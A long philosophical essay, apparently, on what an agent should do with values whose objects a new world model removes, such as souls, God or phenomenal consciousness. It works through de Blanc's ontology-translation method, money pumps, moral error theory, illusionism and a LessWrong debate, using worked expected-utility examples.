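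Mamou himself replies that Broome expects decision theory to determine how finely to describe outcomes, when that question belongs to a separate theory of representation. Anyone who poses a standard decision problem implicitly claims that the description includes everything relevant that the agent cares about. A textbook problem about bets on the color of a ball, for example, assumes that the agent wants money and takes no pleasure in the color itself. Maurice may describe his options as three outcomes or as four, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete. He is irrational if three are enough, but not if he needs four. In Mamou's view, moderate Humeanism neither permits nor forbids splitting outcomes, because it concerns consistency after someone has chosen the description. He concedes that an argument against Humeanism might succeed within a theory of representation.

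Filipović replies that Mamou's proposal does not exclude Herb, because the pairings are very relevant to him. A theory of representation based on what agents care about will struggle to rule anything out, and one that overrides what they care about will bring back the kind of constraint that Humeans reject. This criticism of the proposal seems right to me, but it does not affect the narrower case of mergers.

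Mamou also allows that a description can be bad because it is inconsistent or too detailed. If someone lists the same state twice with different values, her description is inconsistent by her own standards. If no life has a soul, the soul is more like the room temperature in another of his examples. The agent cares about the temperature, but it is the same whichever ball she draws, so it can't affect which bet she should take as long as she values warmth separately from money.

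The critics thus defend a person's right to decide which differences matter. But whether a difference exists is a question of fact, and the former believer has already concluded that this one doesn't.

### Paying for nothing

A money pump is a series of trades that a person accepts one by one and that leaves her where she started, but with less money. Maurice seems vulnerable to one. He pays a little to exchange mountaineering for Rome, and a little more to exchange Rome for home. The trader then offers him mountaineering again, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays a third time to go mountaineering. Broome thinks the trader cheats by changing what Maurice has, as if the trader had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader uses no knowledge that Maurice lacks.

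Someone who still pays for a distinction she no longer believes in can't defend the payment by pointing to a real difference. Suppose a seller issues certificates that state whether a newborn child has a soul. A woman who believes there is no such difference between children pays to exchange a "no soul" certificate for a "soul" one. The seller then crosses out "soul", writes "no soul" again, and offers to correct it for another fee. She can't complain that he took anything from the child, because she thinks there was nothing to take.

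Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that Mamou's proposal forces Humeans either to accept Broome's conclusion or to stop using money pumps to justify the axioms of decision theory. The woman with the certificates avoids this dilemma because she and the seller agree at every step about what she owns.

The argument's practical weight is less clear. Filipović cites a review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) of more than 100 studies, which found no evidence that people who violated the axioms lost money in this way. But even if no such seller ever appeared, the certificates would still show that the woman's preference conflicts with her own beliefs.

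### What is the merged state worth?

Indifference between the two old states does not determine the value of the state that replaces them. Suppose a person's old model gave a life with a soul utility 10 and the same life without one utility 0. The new model merges them into a single state, n, with a single value. She must still choose between n and other things, such as preserving a forest, which has utility 6 in both models. If n has utility 10, she should choose the life, and if it has utility 0, she should choose the forest.

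De Blanc's translation method gives an answer by averaging the old utilities. If its map from new states to old ones gives the state with a soul probability p, then

U(n) = 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p.

To choose the probabilities, de Blanc also uses a second map, from old states to new ones, and tests how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. He translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. The best pair of maps brings these predictions, and the predictions of what the agent will observe, as close as possible to those made without translation. He measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for true probabilities P and approximate probabilities Q is the sum of P ln(P/Q). It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P allows.

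De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and did not apply it to a merger, but the simplest merger is easy to work out.

Suppose each of the two old states persists whatever the agent does, and the two look alike. The new model has no trouble with observations, because n looks the same as both. The old model can also imitate the new one perfectly, since it predicts that the life will continue, with or without a soul. Errors arise only when the new model has to imitate the old one. Starting from a life with a soul, the old model predicts with certainty that the soul will remain. Translating into the new model and back gives this result only probability p, so the error is −ln p. Starting from a life without a soul, the error is −ln(1 − p). The method therefore minimizes

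−ln p − ln(1 − p),

and the minimum is at p = 1/2. The merged state gets utility 5 and loses to the forest.

Now suppose the old model recognized five kinds of soul, each worth 10, and one soulless state worth 0. The same calculation gives each of the six states probability 1/6. The merged state is then worth 50/6, or about 8.33, which is more than the forest is worth.

| Old states that merge | Probability on states with a soul | Value of the merged state | Against the forest, worth 6 |
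|---|---|---|---|
| One with a soul, one without | 1/2 | 5 | Loses |
| Two kinds of soul, one soulless | 2/3 | 6.67 | Wins |
| Five kinds of soul, one soulless | 5/6 | 8.33 | Wins |
| One with a soul, five kinds of soullessness | 1/6 | 1.67 | Loses |

The believer did not value any of the five kinds more than another, and she now thinks that none of the distinctions between them was real. It is hard to see why the number of kinds she once believed in should determine the choice between a life and a forest.

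Adding more of the old model doesn't remove the problem. Suppose it also contained births, and every birth led to a life with a soul. If both models have one kind of birth, the method must reproduce that prediction too, which adds another −ln p. The minimum moves to p = 2/3, and the merged state is worth 6.67. With ten kinds of birth, p is 11/12. Her old certainty that every child has a soul affects the result, but how much depends on how many kinds of birth the model listed.

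One of de Blanc's requirements is that the map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. In the simple example, swapping the state with a soul and the state without one leaves the structure of the old model unchanged. Any method that meets the requirement and gives a single answer must therefore treat the two states alike, whatever measure of error it uses. With six interchangeable states, it must give each 1/6.

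### Other ways of averaging

How an agent counts states also affects more familiar decision rules. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, discusses the Laplace rule, which gives every possibility equal probability when an agent has no idea how likely each one is. Suppose one option pays 8 in the first of two states and 2 in the second, while another pays 1 and 7. Their expected values are 5 and 4, so the first option ranks higher. If the agent splits the second state into two duplicates, each of the three states gets probability 1/3, the expected values become 4 and 5, and the ranking reverses.

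Gustafsson argues that every plausible rule for such decisions has this weakness. Compare an option that pays 2 and 1 in two states with one that pays 1 and 2. By symmetry, they are equally good. Splitting the second state gives payoffs of (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), and if splitting makes no difference, these are still equally good. By symmetry again, (1, 2, 2) is as good as (2, 2, 1). So (2, 1, 1) must be as good as (2, 2, 1), although the latter pays more in one state and never pays less. (The proof also assumes transitivity, and that adding an option does not change how the others compare.)

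Gustafsson's result is about agents who do not know which of several possible states is the real one. The former believer thinks there is one state, so she does not need a rule about ignorance. The result therefore does not help defend de Blanc's method in her case, even though a fault that every plausible rule shares is a poor reason to reject one of them.

She could try to fix the count by treating all old states with equal utility as one. The five kinds of soul would then count once, and the merged state would be worth 5 again. But if she had valued the five kinds at 10, 10.01, 10.02, 10.03 and 10.04, they would count separately, and the merged state's value would jump to about 8.35. Gustafsson considers a stricter principle, close to Broome's, on which two outcomes are the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. This would avoid the jump if rationality required indifference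 among all kinds of soul, but Humeans dispute requirements of that sort.

A more stable average uses the person's old probabilities. In Jeffrey's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. Suppose the believer was 90% sure that any given life had a soul, so that a life was worth 9 to her. If she divides souls into five equally likely kinds, each kind has a probability of 18%, and a life is still worth 9. The number of kinds makes no difference because splitting a possibility also splits its probability.

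This is attractive in practice because someone who was certain that every life had a soul would still value lives at 10. However, someone who had been only 50% sure would now value the same lives at 5. The two agree about everything in the new model, and they agreed about what a soul would be worth. They would choose differently between the life and the forest only because one had been more confident in a distinction that both now reject.

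### Using the soulless value

The simplest alternative is to give the merged state, n, the value of the old soulless one. Both old states contained a body, a mind and a history, which the new model keeps. One also contained a soul, which the new model omits. If the person values n for what is in it, the old soulless state is the better match. On this view n is worth 0, no matter how many kinds of soul the old model recognized or how sure she was of them.

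De Blanc's criterion rules this answer out. Setting p to 0 makes −ln p infinite, because the new model could then never reproduce the prediction that a soul will persist. He makes the models imitate each other because both describe the same reality and should therefore resemble it. That is sensible when the old model was roughly right, as it was about the corridor, but there is no reason for the new model to reproduce a distinction that matched nothing in reality. If we drop the half of the criterion that requires it to do so, however, every value of p does equally well, and the method gives no answer.

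So someone who wants to use the value of the soulless state has to look at what the states mean. That works for souls because one old state is the other with something removed. It doesn't work for the two photon arrangements, "A left, B right" and "B left, A right", because the old model has no unlabelled state whose value the person could use. If she wanted A on the left, averaging her old utilities of 1 and 0 seems reasonable. Counting two states is also less arbitrary here, because there are two ways to assign the labels.

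Even in the example of souls, whether the 0 carries over to n depends on why the person gave a soulless life that value. She may have thought that a body without a soul would feel nothing, however normally it behaved. If so, she was valuing a life without feeling, whereas under the new model people may feel a great deal. The old soulless state then isn't a good match for n, and using its value would lead her to choose the forest over a person for a reason she no longer accepts. If she instead imagined a life with every ordinary joy and sorrow and still judged it worthless without a soul, the 0 does apply to the lives around her.

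## Dropping the value altogether

A person can rank two merged states equally and still care about souls. She gave up her preference only because she stopped believing that there were two states to choose between, and it would return if she went back to her old model. Someone who has dropped the value could start believing in souls again without wanting anyone to have one. We can tell the two people apart by asking whether they would care about souls again if souls turned out to exist.

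A person who chooses retention also says yes, so the question identifies elimination but doesn't distinguish retention from indifference. Someone who has attached the old concern to something else might answer either way.

The answers lead to different choices if there is any doubt about the new model. Suppose again that the utility of a life is its happiness plus a bonus of 100 for a soul, and that a ceremony takes away one point of happiness and secures a soul if souls exist. For someone who keeps the value and thinks souls exist with probability p, the expected gain from the ceremony is 100p − 1, so she should take part if p is above 1%. If p is 0.5%, she should skip the ceremony but still be willing to give up almost half a point of happiness for an experiment that would settle whether souls exist. Someone who has dropped the value should refuse both the ceremony and the experiment at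 any probability.

With this utility function, a person who is certain there are no souls makes the same choices whether she keeps the value or drops it. If she isn't certain, dropping it means giving up something that, by her present values, could matter a great deal. So the case for dropping the value has to rest on whether the concern still makes sense, since dropping it has no practical benefit except perhaps relief from a hopeless wish.

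### A concern built on a mistake

Suppose a man is proud of his noble blood because he grew up believing it was a different substance from other people's, and then he learns that it isn't. He could go on wishing it were, or become proud of his family's history instead. But he may also ask why a difference in blood would ever have been a reason for pride, and find no answer except that everyone around him thought it was. If chemists then announced that noble blood was different after all, he would be interested, but the news wouldn't make him any prouder.

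Elimination is easiest to defend in cases like this one, because the man's concern depended on a mistake and without the mistake he has no reason for it. Learning that noble blood is ordinary also gives him no reason to admire his family's history instead. If he says the history was what he valued all along, he is presenting a choice as a discovery. He is free to adopt a new value, but he should argue for it on its merits.

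However, the argument doesn't cover every false belief. Someone who hates his neighbor for poisoning his dog should stop when he learns that the dog died of old age. If new evidence showed that the neighbor was guilty after all, the hatred would return, because he still objects to poisoning dogs. Only his belief about the neighbor was mistaken. Similarly, a former believer in souls may have understood quite well what an immortal soul would be and why it would be good to have one. The fact that souls don't exist doesn't show that she was wrong about that. Eliminating the value is justified only if there is a further reason to think that her mistake also explains why she valued having a soul.

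### Wei Dai on nihilism

Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, raised a more general doubt about substitutes. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, with goals defined in terms of everyday objects such as coins. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes coins as input, so the program crashes when it receives particles instead. Dai thinks people avoid this problem by keeping their everyday model and using physics only for particular problems. He doubts that this will work in a future where people may have many copies or merge into group minds.

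Dai then asked what is wrong with concluding that the problem has no solution. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they would accept a translation of their values only if it followed from some principle. But evolution put our everyday world models together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate values that depend on them. In that case, he suggested, nihilism would be a legitimate response, though he allowed that it might be premature now.

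One reply was that the problem has too many solutions. If the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in the house it was built for, a great many translations will work. Further requirements would rule out some of them, but it isn't obvious that they would ever rule out all of them, unless one requirement is that only one translation be possible.

This reply doesn't fully answer Dai, because someone who dislikes arbitrariness will object to choosing among many equally good translations. But it weakens the case for nihilism. Two ways of extending a concern for pain to strange new minds may be equally defensible, and both may still condemn torturing a neighbor. Someone who gives up the concern entirely because of the strange cases must care more about avoiding arbitrariness than about anyone's pain. That would be an odd priority, and it is unclear why the dislike of arbitrariness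 should survive when other values don't.

Other contributors saw no crisis, since they had little trouble applying morality in daily life. One counterexample was the question of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain. Another contributor was depressed for about two weeks after giving up the belief that the universe has meaning, then asked why they still cared about anything, decided that they were built to care, and found that this was enough. This is a clear example of a person who lost a supposed foundation for caring and went on caring, but a single anecdote is weak evidence, and someone else in the thread warned that nihilism does sometimes drive people out of their minds.

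### If all moral claims are false

Philosophers have debated a similar choice about morality. Moral error theorists hold that moral claims are attempts to state objective facts, and that no such facts exist, so claims such as "murder is wrong" are false. Matt Lutz (2014), in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, asks what someone who believes this should do next. He imagines Errol, an error theorist whose friend Rachel is watching a news report about a serial killer. Rachel asks him, "Isn't this awful?" Errol finds the question hard to answer because he thinks nothing is awful in the sense she means.

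Lutz asks what an error theorist *should* do. To avoid the apparent inconsistency in that question, he uses "should" only for what would serve the goals that nearly everyone has, such as holding true beliefs and getting along with friends. He compares four answers.

Ian Hinckfuss and Richard Garner recommend abolition, which means that error theorists should stop thinking, talking and acting in moral terms, just as chemists stopped talking about phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things. Lutz doubts that people can do this, since moral habits begin in early childhood. Even if Errol can, he will have to be evasive with Rachel or tell her that the killer did nothing wrong. He may also lose a useful check on his own behavior.

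Jonas Olson recommends that Errol keep believing that murder is wrong in everyday life, and believe that nothing is wrong when he is in the seminar room. Olson compares this to getting carried away by a speech from a politician we know to be a liar. Lutz objects that a listener who gets carried away has changed his mind while the speech lasts. If Errol holds both beliefs at once, he is irrational, and if he alternates between them, his convictions are very unstable.

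Richard Joyce recommends treating morality as a useful fiction. A fan of Sherlock Holmes can walk around London pointing out where Holmes saw Moriarty, without believing the stories. But as Lutz points out, even the keenest fan doesn't run to Baker Street to warn Holmes. For the moral fiction to stop Errol from stealing when he otherwise would, he has to act as if it were true.

Lutz prefers substitution. He thinks a concept such as God consists of several commitments, some of them essential. Being perfectly good is essential to being God, for example, but having given Moses the Ten Commandments is not. If nothing real satisfies every essential commitment of morality, Errol can remove the one that fails and use what is left, which Lutz calls the "salvaged concept". In the version Lutz develops most, Errol replaces the belief that murder is wrong with the belief that he disapproves of murder.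 He keeps using the same words, which is slightly deceptive, but Rachel mostly wants to know whether he shares her horror, and he does.

| Advice | Nearest response to a lost distinction | Main cost, according to Lutz |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Elimination | Loses moral conversation and a guide to action |
| Continued belief | Retention, but without admitting in daily life that the thing is absent | Contradictory or unstable beliefs |
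| Useful fiction | Retention, with pretense that the thing exists | Self-deception, or no effect on behavior |
| Substitution | Reinterpretation | Some deception of listeners |

Abolition doesn't perfectly match elimination. If someone discovered phlogiston, chemists would start talking about it again, and an abolitionist whose only complaint is that moral claims are false should be equally ready to change his mind. Garner also blames morality for promoting war and other conflicts. That complaint would still apply if there were moral facts, so it comes closer to elimination.

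Lutz has a good answer to the charge of presenting a choice as a discovery, because he openly says that the salvaged concept isn't morality. But if the old belief is gone and the new one isn't moral, it is unclear how substitution differs from abolition. François Jaquet argues in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* (2020) that proposals of this kind are only variants of abolition. Much of this dispute seems to be about labels, since an abolitionist may also go on hating murder. In practice, though, Lutz builds the new values from the old ones, changing as little as possible, while an abolitionist relies on whatever else he cares about. Lutz adds that his method is safer if error theory is wrong, because someone who stays close to the old morality may follow real moral reasons without knowing it.

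### Should illusionists stop valuing consciousness?

Many people think pain is bad because of how it feels. Philosophers call this felt quality phenomenal consciousness, and illusionists deny that it exists. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that illusionists such as Keith Frankish accept that people have experiences but think introspection misrepresents ordinary functional states as having a special inner quality. David Chalmers and other critics object that even the illusion of being in pain is something a person feels. Illusionists answer that the illusion is itself a functional state, a disposition to believe in such qualities and react accordingly.

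If they are right, should we stop valuing consciousness? *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes sentientism, the view that moral standing depends on the capacity for conscious feelings, as credible and says it has many supporters. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists Peter Carruthers, François Kammerer and Neil Levy among those who reject the moral importance of phenomenal consciousness, and Leonard Dung among recent defenders of sentience. Levy holds that a creature's functional properties may be enough for moral standing, with phenomenal consciousness adding little.

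Kammerer (2019), in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, builds the test for elimination into his main thesis. "Phenomenal Value" is the claim that some ordinary phenomenal states have intrinsic value, *or would have it if they existed*. An illusionist can accept this, just as someone who doesn't believe in dragons can agree that a real one would be frightening. Kammerer describes three options:

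- The nihilist accepts Phenomenal Value and adds that nothing else real has intrinsic value. Since phenomenal states don't exist, nothing has any.
- The moderate accepts Phenomenal Value but thinks that other things have value too.
- The conservative rejects Phenomenal Value.

Only the conservative has eliminated the value. The nihilist reaches a far more extreme conclusion by keeping it.

Kammerer defends Phenomenal Value with the case of Piotr, who wakes every night in the worst pain imaginable, can't move or speak, and remembers nothing in the morning. This seems bad because of what Piotr feels. Zombie Piotr is physically identical but feels nothing. He still has a functional desire for his state to stop, so his nights may also be bad, but they seem less bad. Kammerer argues that if their nights were equally bad, Piotr's suffering would have two separate sources of badness that always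 happened to match exactly. Kammerer therefore leans toward the moderate option and accepts that real pain, which on his view is like Zombie Piotr's, is less bad than people thought.

Giving less weight to pain could change decisions. Suppose someone assigns a value of −100 to an episode of torture and −60 to the loss of a forest, then becomes an illusionist about consciousness and halves the badness of pain. The torture now has a value of −50, so by her own values she should let it happen to save the forest. If she had valued only supposedly conscious states, she could reduce all her values in the same proportion, and her ranking would stay the same.

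Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, thinks no such reduction is necessary. When he imagines Piotr's pain, he recalls his own worst pain and adds the thought that it is irreducibly subjective. He compares this to imagining an animal with a vital force, which means imagining an ordinary animal and adding a theory about it. If illusionism is true, the pain he recalls was a functional state, and it was still terrible. Zombie Piotr's pain seems milder only because people imagine a few desires and judgments instead of the whole complicated state. Illusionists need not conclude that pain is less bad, just as biologists who gave up vital forces did not conclude that nothing was alive.

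Both philosophers also try to separate the feeling of pain from its functions. Kammerer imagines Andrei, whose brain and behavior are exactly like Piotr's but who feels bliss, and finds it unacceptable to say that Andrei's state is as bad as Piotr's. Frankish tries to imagine someone who feels agony but isn't tense, doesn't want relief and doesn't believe he is in pain. Frankish can't really picture this, and he doesn't think it would be worse than having all the reactions without the feeling. An illusionist has reason to distrust both intuitions, because if illusionism is true, nobody has ever had the feeling, with or without the functions.

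Frankish's argument therefore supports the claim that actual pain is bad better than it supports dropping the value. He says he has no idea whether direct acquaintance with a truly phenomenal pain would be worse than what people now suffer.

### Ethics without sentience

Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics without sentience*, goes further and gives two arguments that ethics should stop relying on phenomenal consciousness, even if it exists but is a physical process quite unlike what introspection suggests.

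One argument for no longer valuing consciousness concerns indeterminacy. Suppose human consciousness turns out to be a way of broadcasting information through the brain. Some animals will have processes that resemble it in some respects but not others, and there may be no fact about whether these count as consciousness. People would have to settle the matter by choosing how to use the word, which is a poor basis for deciding whether an animal matters morally.

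The other concerns justification. People are confident that pain is bad because its badness seems obvious when they attend to it. If introspection is seriously wrong about what pain is, they should trust it less about whether pain is bad. This is the further reason that the general case for elimination lacked, because the mistake affects the grounds for the value as well as the belief that the thing exists, as it did with noble blood.

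Kammerer himself doesn't quite eliminate the value, however. He thinks phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, but also that reflection on the concept shows that phenomenal pain would be bad if it did, so he would care about it again if he came to believe in it. He removes only its role in deciding how to treat real creatures, and suggests that desires could take over this role. An animal in pain usually wants the pain to stop, and scientists can study what animals want without settling what they feel.

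Dung defends sentience against both arguments. According to *Sentientism still under threat* (Kammerer 2024), he replies to the argument from indeterminacy that our concept of consciousness may contain enough functional conditions to pick out a single natural kind. Kammerer answers that several kinds will probably fit, some functional and some neural, and that they won't always occur together in other species. He also objects that Dung defends only the claim that consciousness sometimes contributes to value. A nearly identical unconscious state could matter just as much under that claim, so it gives little guidance about which creatures to protect. Kammerer seems right that this weaker claim isn't what most people mean when they say sentience matters.

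Kammerer's replacement has its own weakness, since our desires may also seem important partly because of how it feels to have them. He says that a purely functional concept of desire avoids the problem, because whatever reasons we have for valuing desires in that sense don't depend on introspection. But it isn't obvious that people would still be confident in those reasons if they thought of desires only as functional states.

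### Does elimination spread?

If the argument against consciousness can also threaten desire, the person may keep dropping values until she has none. Whether this happens depends on how her values are connected and how general her reason for dropping the first one was.

Someone who valued souls in addition to happiness can stop valuing souls and value happiness as before. Dropping the value is harder for a believer who counted happiness only in lives with souls. To stop caring about souls, she has to value equally happy lives the same with or without one. She could do this by counting happiness in both or in neither, so she has to decide whether happiness is worth anything without a soul.

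Consciousness may be a condition of this kind. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers tentatively suggests that friendship, knowledge and satisfied desires are genuinely valuable only to conscious beings. He isn't an illusionist, but someone who accepted both his suggestion and illusionism would have to conclude that none of these things has genuine value for anyone. She could avoid that conclusion by dropping the condition, though she would still need some reason to think that friendship matters. Chalmers's own intuitions leave some room for dropping it. He would save one conscious human over five zombies, but he is unsure whether to save one conscious chicken or a planet of zombies.

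Even when the other values survive, they may be poorly developed. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion considered someone who puts avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. As long as any act might affect God's displeasure even slightly, her other preferences almost never influence her choices. Once she stops believing in God, she has to rely on those preferences entirely, and she may never have worked out what they are.

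How many values the argument calls into question matters more. Learning that there are no souls gives people no reason to stop caring about happiness, but learning that introspection is unreliable casts doubt on everything whose value they know by introspection. Some philosophers argue that natural selection gave us our intuitions about value regardless of whether they were true, which would discredit nearly all of those intuitions. Kammerer notes that the most radical version of this argument leads to nihilism. Dai's demand for a principled translation is almost as broad, since it applies to any value that people express in everyday terms.

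Lutz tries to limit error theory to morality and keep the reasons that come from a person's own goals. *What If There's Nothing You Should Do?*, an essay published by IAI, argues that the best arguments for error theory apply to more than moral judgments. If they apply to all judgments about what anyone should do, Errol has no reason to keep his moral beliefs, but he also has no reason to give them up, because "you should drop this value" is false too. The theory could still be true, and Errol might lose interest in everything after accepting it, but he couldn't say that it gave him a reason to.

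## Keeping the value and judging that the world lacks it

Thane Ruthenis, a contributor to LessWrong, argued in a 2022 discussion that people can lose their religion without any change in their values. In Ruthenis's example, a boy walks home from school looking forward to the cake his mother promised to bake, and finds that she was too busy to make it. He no longer believes there is a cake, and he may look for biscuits instead, but he likes cake as much as before. Similarly, a former believer would still value God if God existed. She has learned that the world fits her values less well than she thought, so only her beliefs and plans have to change.

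Keeping the value in this way, called retention, fits a common account of how desires differ from beliefs. If Sam believes that it is sunny in London when it is raining, he should change his belief. If he wants it to be sunny, the rain disappoints him but doesn't show that he was wrong to want sunshine.

Many atheists seem to value God's existence even though they believe that God does not exist. Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, notes that they regret God's absence. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, also an atheist, has the opposite preference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism* quotes him as hoping that there is no God, because "I don't want the universe to be like that."

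### Will people go on caring?

Ruthenis was replying to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who doubted that many human values would survive a much better understanding of the world. Ngo thinks these values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which evolution had produced as rough guides to reproductive success. Rules of thumb tend to rely on loose concepts, and it can be hard to keep caring about a loose concept after seeing how it works. In one of his examples, a person who disapproves of betting learns to think carefully about uncertainty and realizes that every action is a kind of bet. Ngo worries that happiness, too, might not make much sense as a concept to someone who fully understood minds.

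Every option turns out to involve a bet, whereas souls turn out not to exist, but the effect on choice is the same. If she subtracts 5 from the value of any option that involves a bet, she subtracts 5 from everything and her decisions don't change. Another contributor sensibly answered that buying groceries carries little risk and real gambling carries a lot. Her old concept of betting was too loose, but her concern was real, and she can restate it more precisely as an objection to large gambles.

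Ngo's worry is also partly about where values come from, like the argument from natural selection. Dale and Saad relate that argument to the choice of values for AI systems in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Such an argument could apply even to a value whose concepts were perfectly clear.

Ruthenis answered Ngo by listing what might happen to someone who says she values faith in God. She may value faith for its own sake, in which case she will refuse to change her mind. She may value something that came with it, such as a sense of spiritual purpose, and can now pursue that directly. Or she may have valued an accurate picture of the world all along and thought that God was part of it. She doesn't lose a value in any of these cases, and Ruthenis suggested that values might even be defined as whatever survives a change of world model.

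That definition would settle the dispute too easily. If a woman prayed daily for forty years and then stopped caring about God after reading some physics, the definition implies that she had never valued God. No case could count against the theory, because any value that disappeared would, by definition, never have been a value. Another participant in the discussion, NickGabs, expected to change values significantly on becoming convinced that physics fully explains the mind. NickGabs could be mistaken about this, but it would take evidence to show it.

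Ngo and Ruthenis may both be partly right. Ngo is mostly predicting what people will do, and perhaps few of them will go on caring about things they no longer believe in. Retention, as a position about rationality, requires only that a person who does go on caring makes no mistake.

### If God makes other things good

The boy's other pleasures don't depend on the cake, but many believers think God's will determines what is right and wrong, so for them the loss of God affects the value of everything else. A commenter raised this objection, and Ruthenis replied that values based on divine commands are only instrumental, since the believer values charity because God says to value it.

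Ruthenis is right that a believer of this kind cares about charity because of another concern, but "instrumental" isn't quite the right word. A hammer has instrumental value because it helps to produce something else, whereas she thinks God's command is what makes charity good. How much of her concern for charity survives without God depends on whether she also values the help itself. Suppose she gives an act of charity a value of 5 for the help it provides and 20 more for God's approval. Without God, it is still worth 5. If she instead thinks help has value only when God commands it, the act is now worth nothing to her, and she has kept her values intact but has no reason left to be charitable.

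A change in values can also force a change in belief. Ballard (2024), in *The Threat of Anti-Theism*, considers the view that God's existence would be bad for us. Ballard argues that most practicing believers can't accept this view and keep their faith, even though whether something is good for us is logically independent of whether it is true. If the view is correct, what they believe about God is false. This argument doesn't count against retention, which requires only that someone can stop believing in a good God and still think that such a God would be good.

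One commenter in the discussion raised a more radical objection. A devout person's idea of "the world" already includes God, so she can't judge a godless world to be simply a worse one. The commenter thought that a believer who loses her faith is replaced by a different agent, one her earlier self would not accept as a successor. Ruthenis suspected that religions teach people to think this way because it keeps them in the religion, and pointed out that the person may later deny that anything so drastic happened. A former believer who can still explain why she wanted God to exist seems to have kept enough of the old agent that she could still hold the value.

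### When every state is worth zero

The commenter who thought that a lapsed believer becomes a different agent also imagined a robot that cares only about pleasant experiences and then learns that nothing in its universe has any experiences or ever could. Ruthenis accepted that the universe is worthless to such an agent and didn't see why this was a problem for his view. The commenter conceded that a value of zero everywhere is at least consistent. The robot has no reason to do one thing over another, like Tegmark's AI once it knows there are no souls.

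This result depends on complete certainty. Suppose the robot still thinks there is a probability p that experiences are real. An option that would then produce h units of pleasure has an expected value of

p × h + (1 − p) × 0 = ph.

If p is 1%, an option with h = 7 is worth 0.07 and one with h = 3 is worth 0.03, so the robot still prefers the first. As long as its actions don't affect p, it will behave exactly as it did before the discovery, even when choosing between gambles, because multiplying the utility of every option by the same positive number doesn't change which one is best. An agent that values nothing else has no reason to stop acting this way until p is exactly zero.

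Even a slight additional concern changes this. If the robot also cares about saving electricity, and the option with h = 3 is better by 0.1 in that respect, the robot chooses that option when 4p is less than 0.1, that is, when p is below 2.5%. Someone who regards soulless happiness as a fraud might assign happiness a utility of h if souls exist and −h if they don't. Her expected utility is then (2p − 1)h, so she prefers less happiness once p falls below 50%.

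### Acting on a one percent chance

Most people care about several things, so a more typical person values both ordinary happiness and her soul. If, as in the ceremony example, her soul's fate is worth 100 points to her and she still thinks there is a 1% chance that souls exist, an act that would secure a good fate has an expected benefit of 1 point, which is a lot when happiness is scored from 0 to 10.

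However, her credence matters only if she can do something about her soul. If she thinks God long ago fixed the fate of any souls that exist, her chance of a good fate is the same whatever she does, so it cancels out when she compares her options. She may also give some credence to opposing doctrines. If she assigns 0.6% to a religion in which a rite saves the soul and 0.4% to one in which the same rite ruins it, the expected benefit of the rite falls from 1 to 0.2.

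The expected benefit also shrinks as evidence against souls accumulates. Suppose she learns something that was 20 times as likely if there are no souls. Her odds in favor of souls fall from 1:99 to 1:1,980, a probability of about 0.05%, and the expected benefit falls to about 0.05. She will act more and more like someone who has dropped the value, although she still thinks a soul's fate is worth 100.

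Very large values still matter at low probabilities. At a probability of 0.05%, a fate worth a million points has an expected value of 500, and any positive probability of an infinite reward outweighs every finite good. This is the reasoning of Pascal's wager, and it would make losing one's faith almost irrelevant to how one should live.

Even someone with no doubts about God has a reason not to treat the value of God or the soul as infinite. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers suggest that God's infinite goodness makes every world with God infinitely good. A world with God and a genocide would then be no worse than an otherwise identical world without the genocide, which is very hard to accept.

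### Making the missing thing

The boy can bake a cake himself, and Ruthenis suggested that other people might likewise try to create what they have found to be missing. Keeping the value can therefore affect what someone does even if she is certain that the thing doesn't exist yet. If a soul would be worth 100 points and a research project to produce one would reduce happiness by one point, she should support the project if its chance of success is above 1%, but she would have no reason to if she had dropped the value.

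Whether the project could ever succeed depends on what she wanted. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can bake a cake in the past, so if the boy wanted cake that evening, it is too late. Nobody can create an uncreated creator either. But people often want God to exist because of what God would provide, such as justice for the wronged or a life after death. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to the view that these goods make God's existence desirable: a very powerful and good being slightly inferior to God could also provide them. That being could fully satisfy someone who wanted only those goods, but not someone who wanted God.

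For someone who cares about souls, refusing to change her world model because the change would lower her expected value is usually a mistake, since believing in souls doesn't produce any. One participant in the discussion defended such refusals, arguing that rationality is about winning. Suppose her credence in souls is 10%, and a demanding religious practice lowers her happiness by 4 points but secures a fate worth 100 if she has a soul. Without further evidence she should practice, for an expected net gain of 10 − 4 = 6. With a perfect test for souls, she would practice only if it found them, for a net gain of 96, and otherwise lose nothing. Her expected gain would then be 0.1 × 96 = 9.6, which is 3.6 more than without the test, so by her own values she should be willing to give up as much as 3.6 points to take it.

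The calculation changes if she also values the hope that her beliefs give her. If a negative result would take away 5 points of comfort, the expected loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and she does better to avoid the test, though she would be protecting her comfort rather than her soul. Believing things for comfort can also damage the rest of her thinking. As someone replied in the discussion, an agent has to be unusually good at overcoming the limits of its own mind to avoid that damage.

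The commenter who pointed out that nobody can bake a cake in the past thought that God could keep a central place in someone's life "with no support from reality". Mathematicians care about inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite numbers so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist, even though nobody expects to find one in the physical world. Similarly, a person who knows that there is no perfectly good being might keep asking what such a being would want her to do, and find the answers useful.

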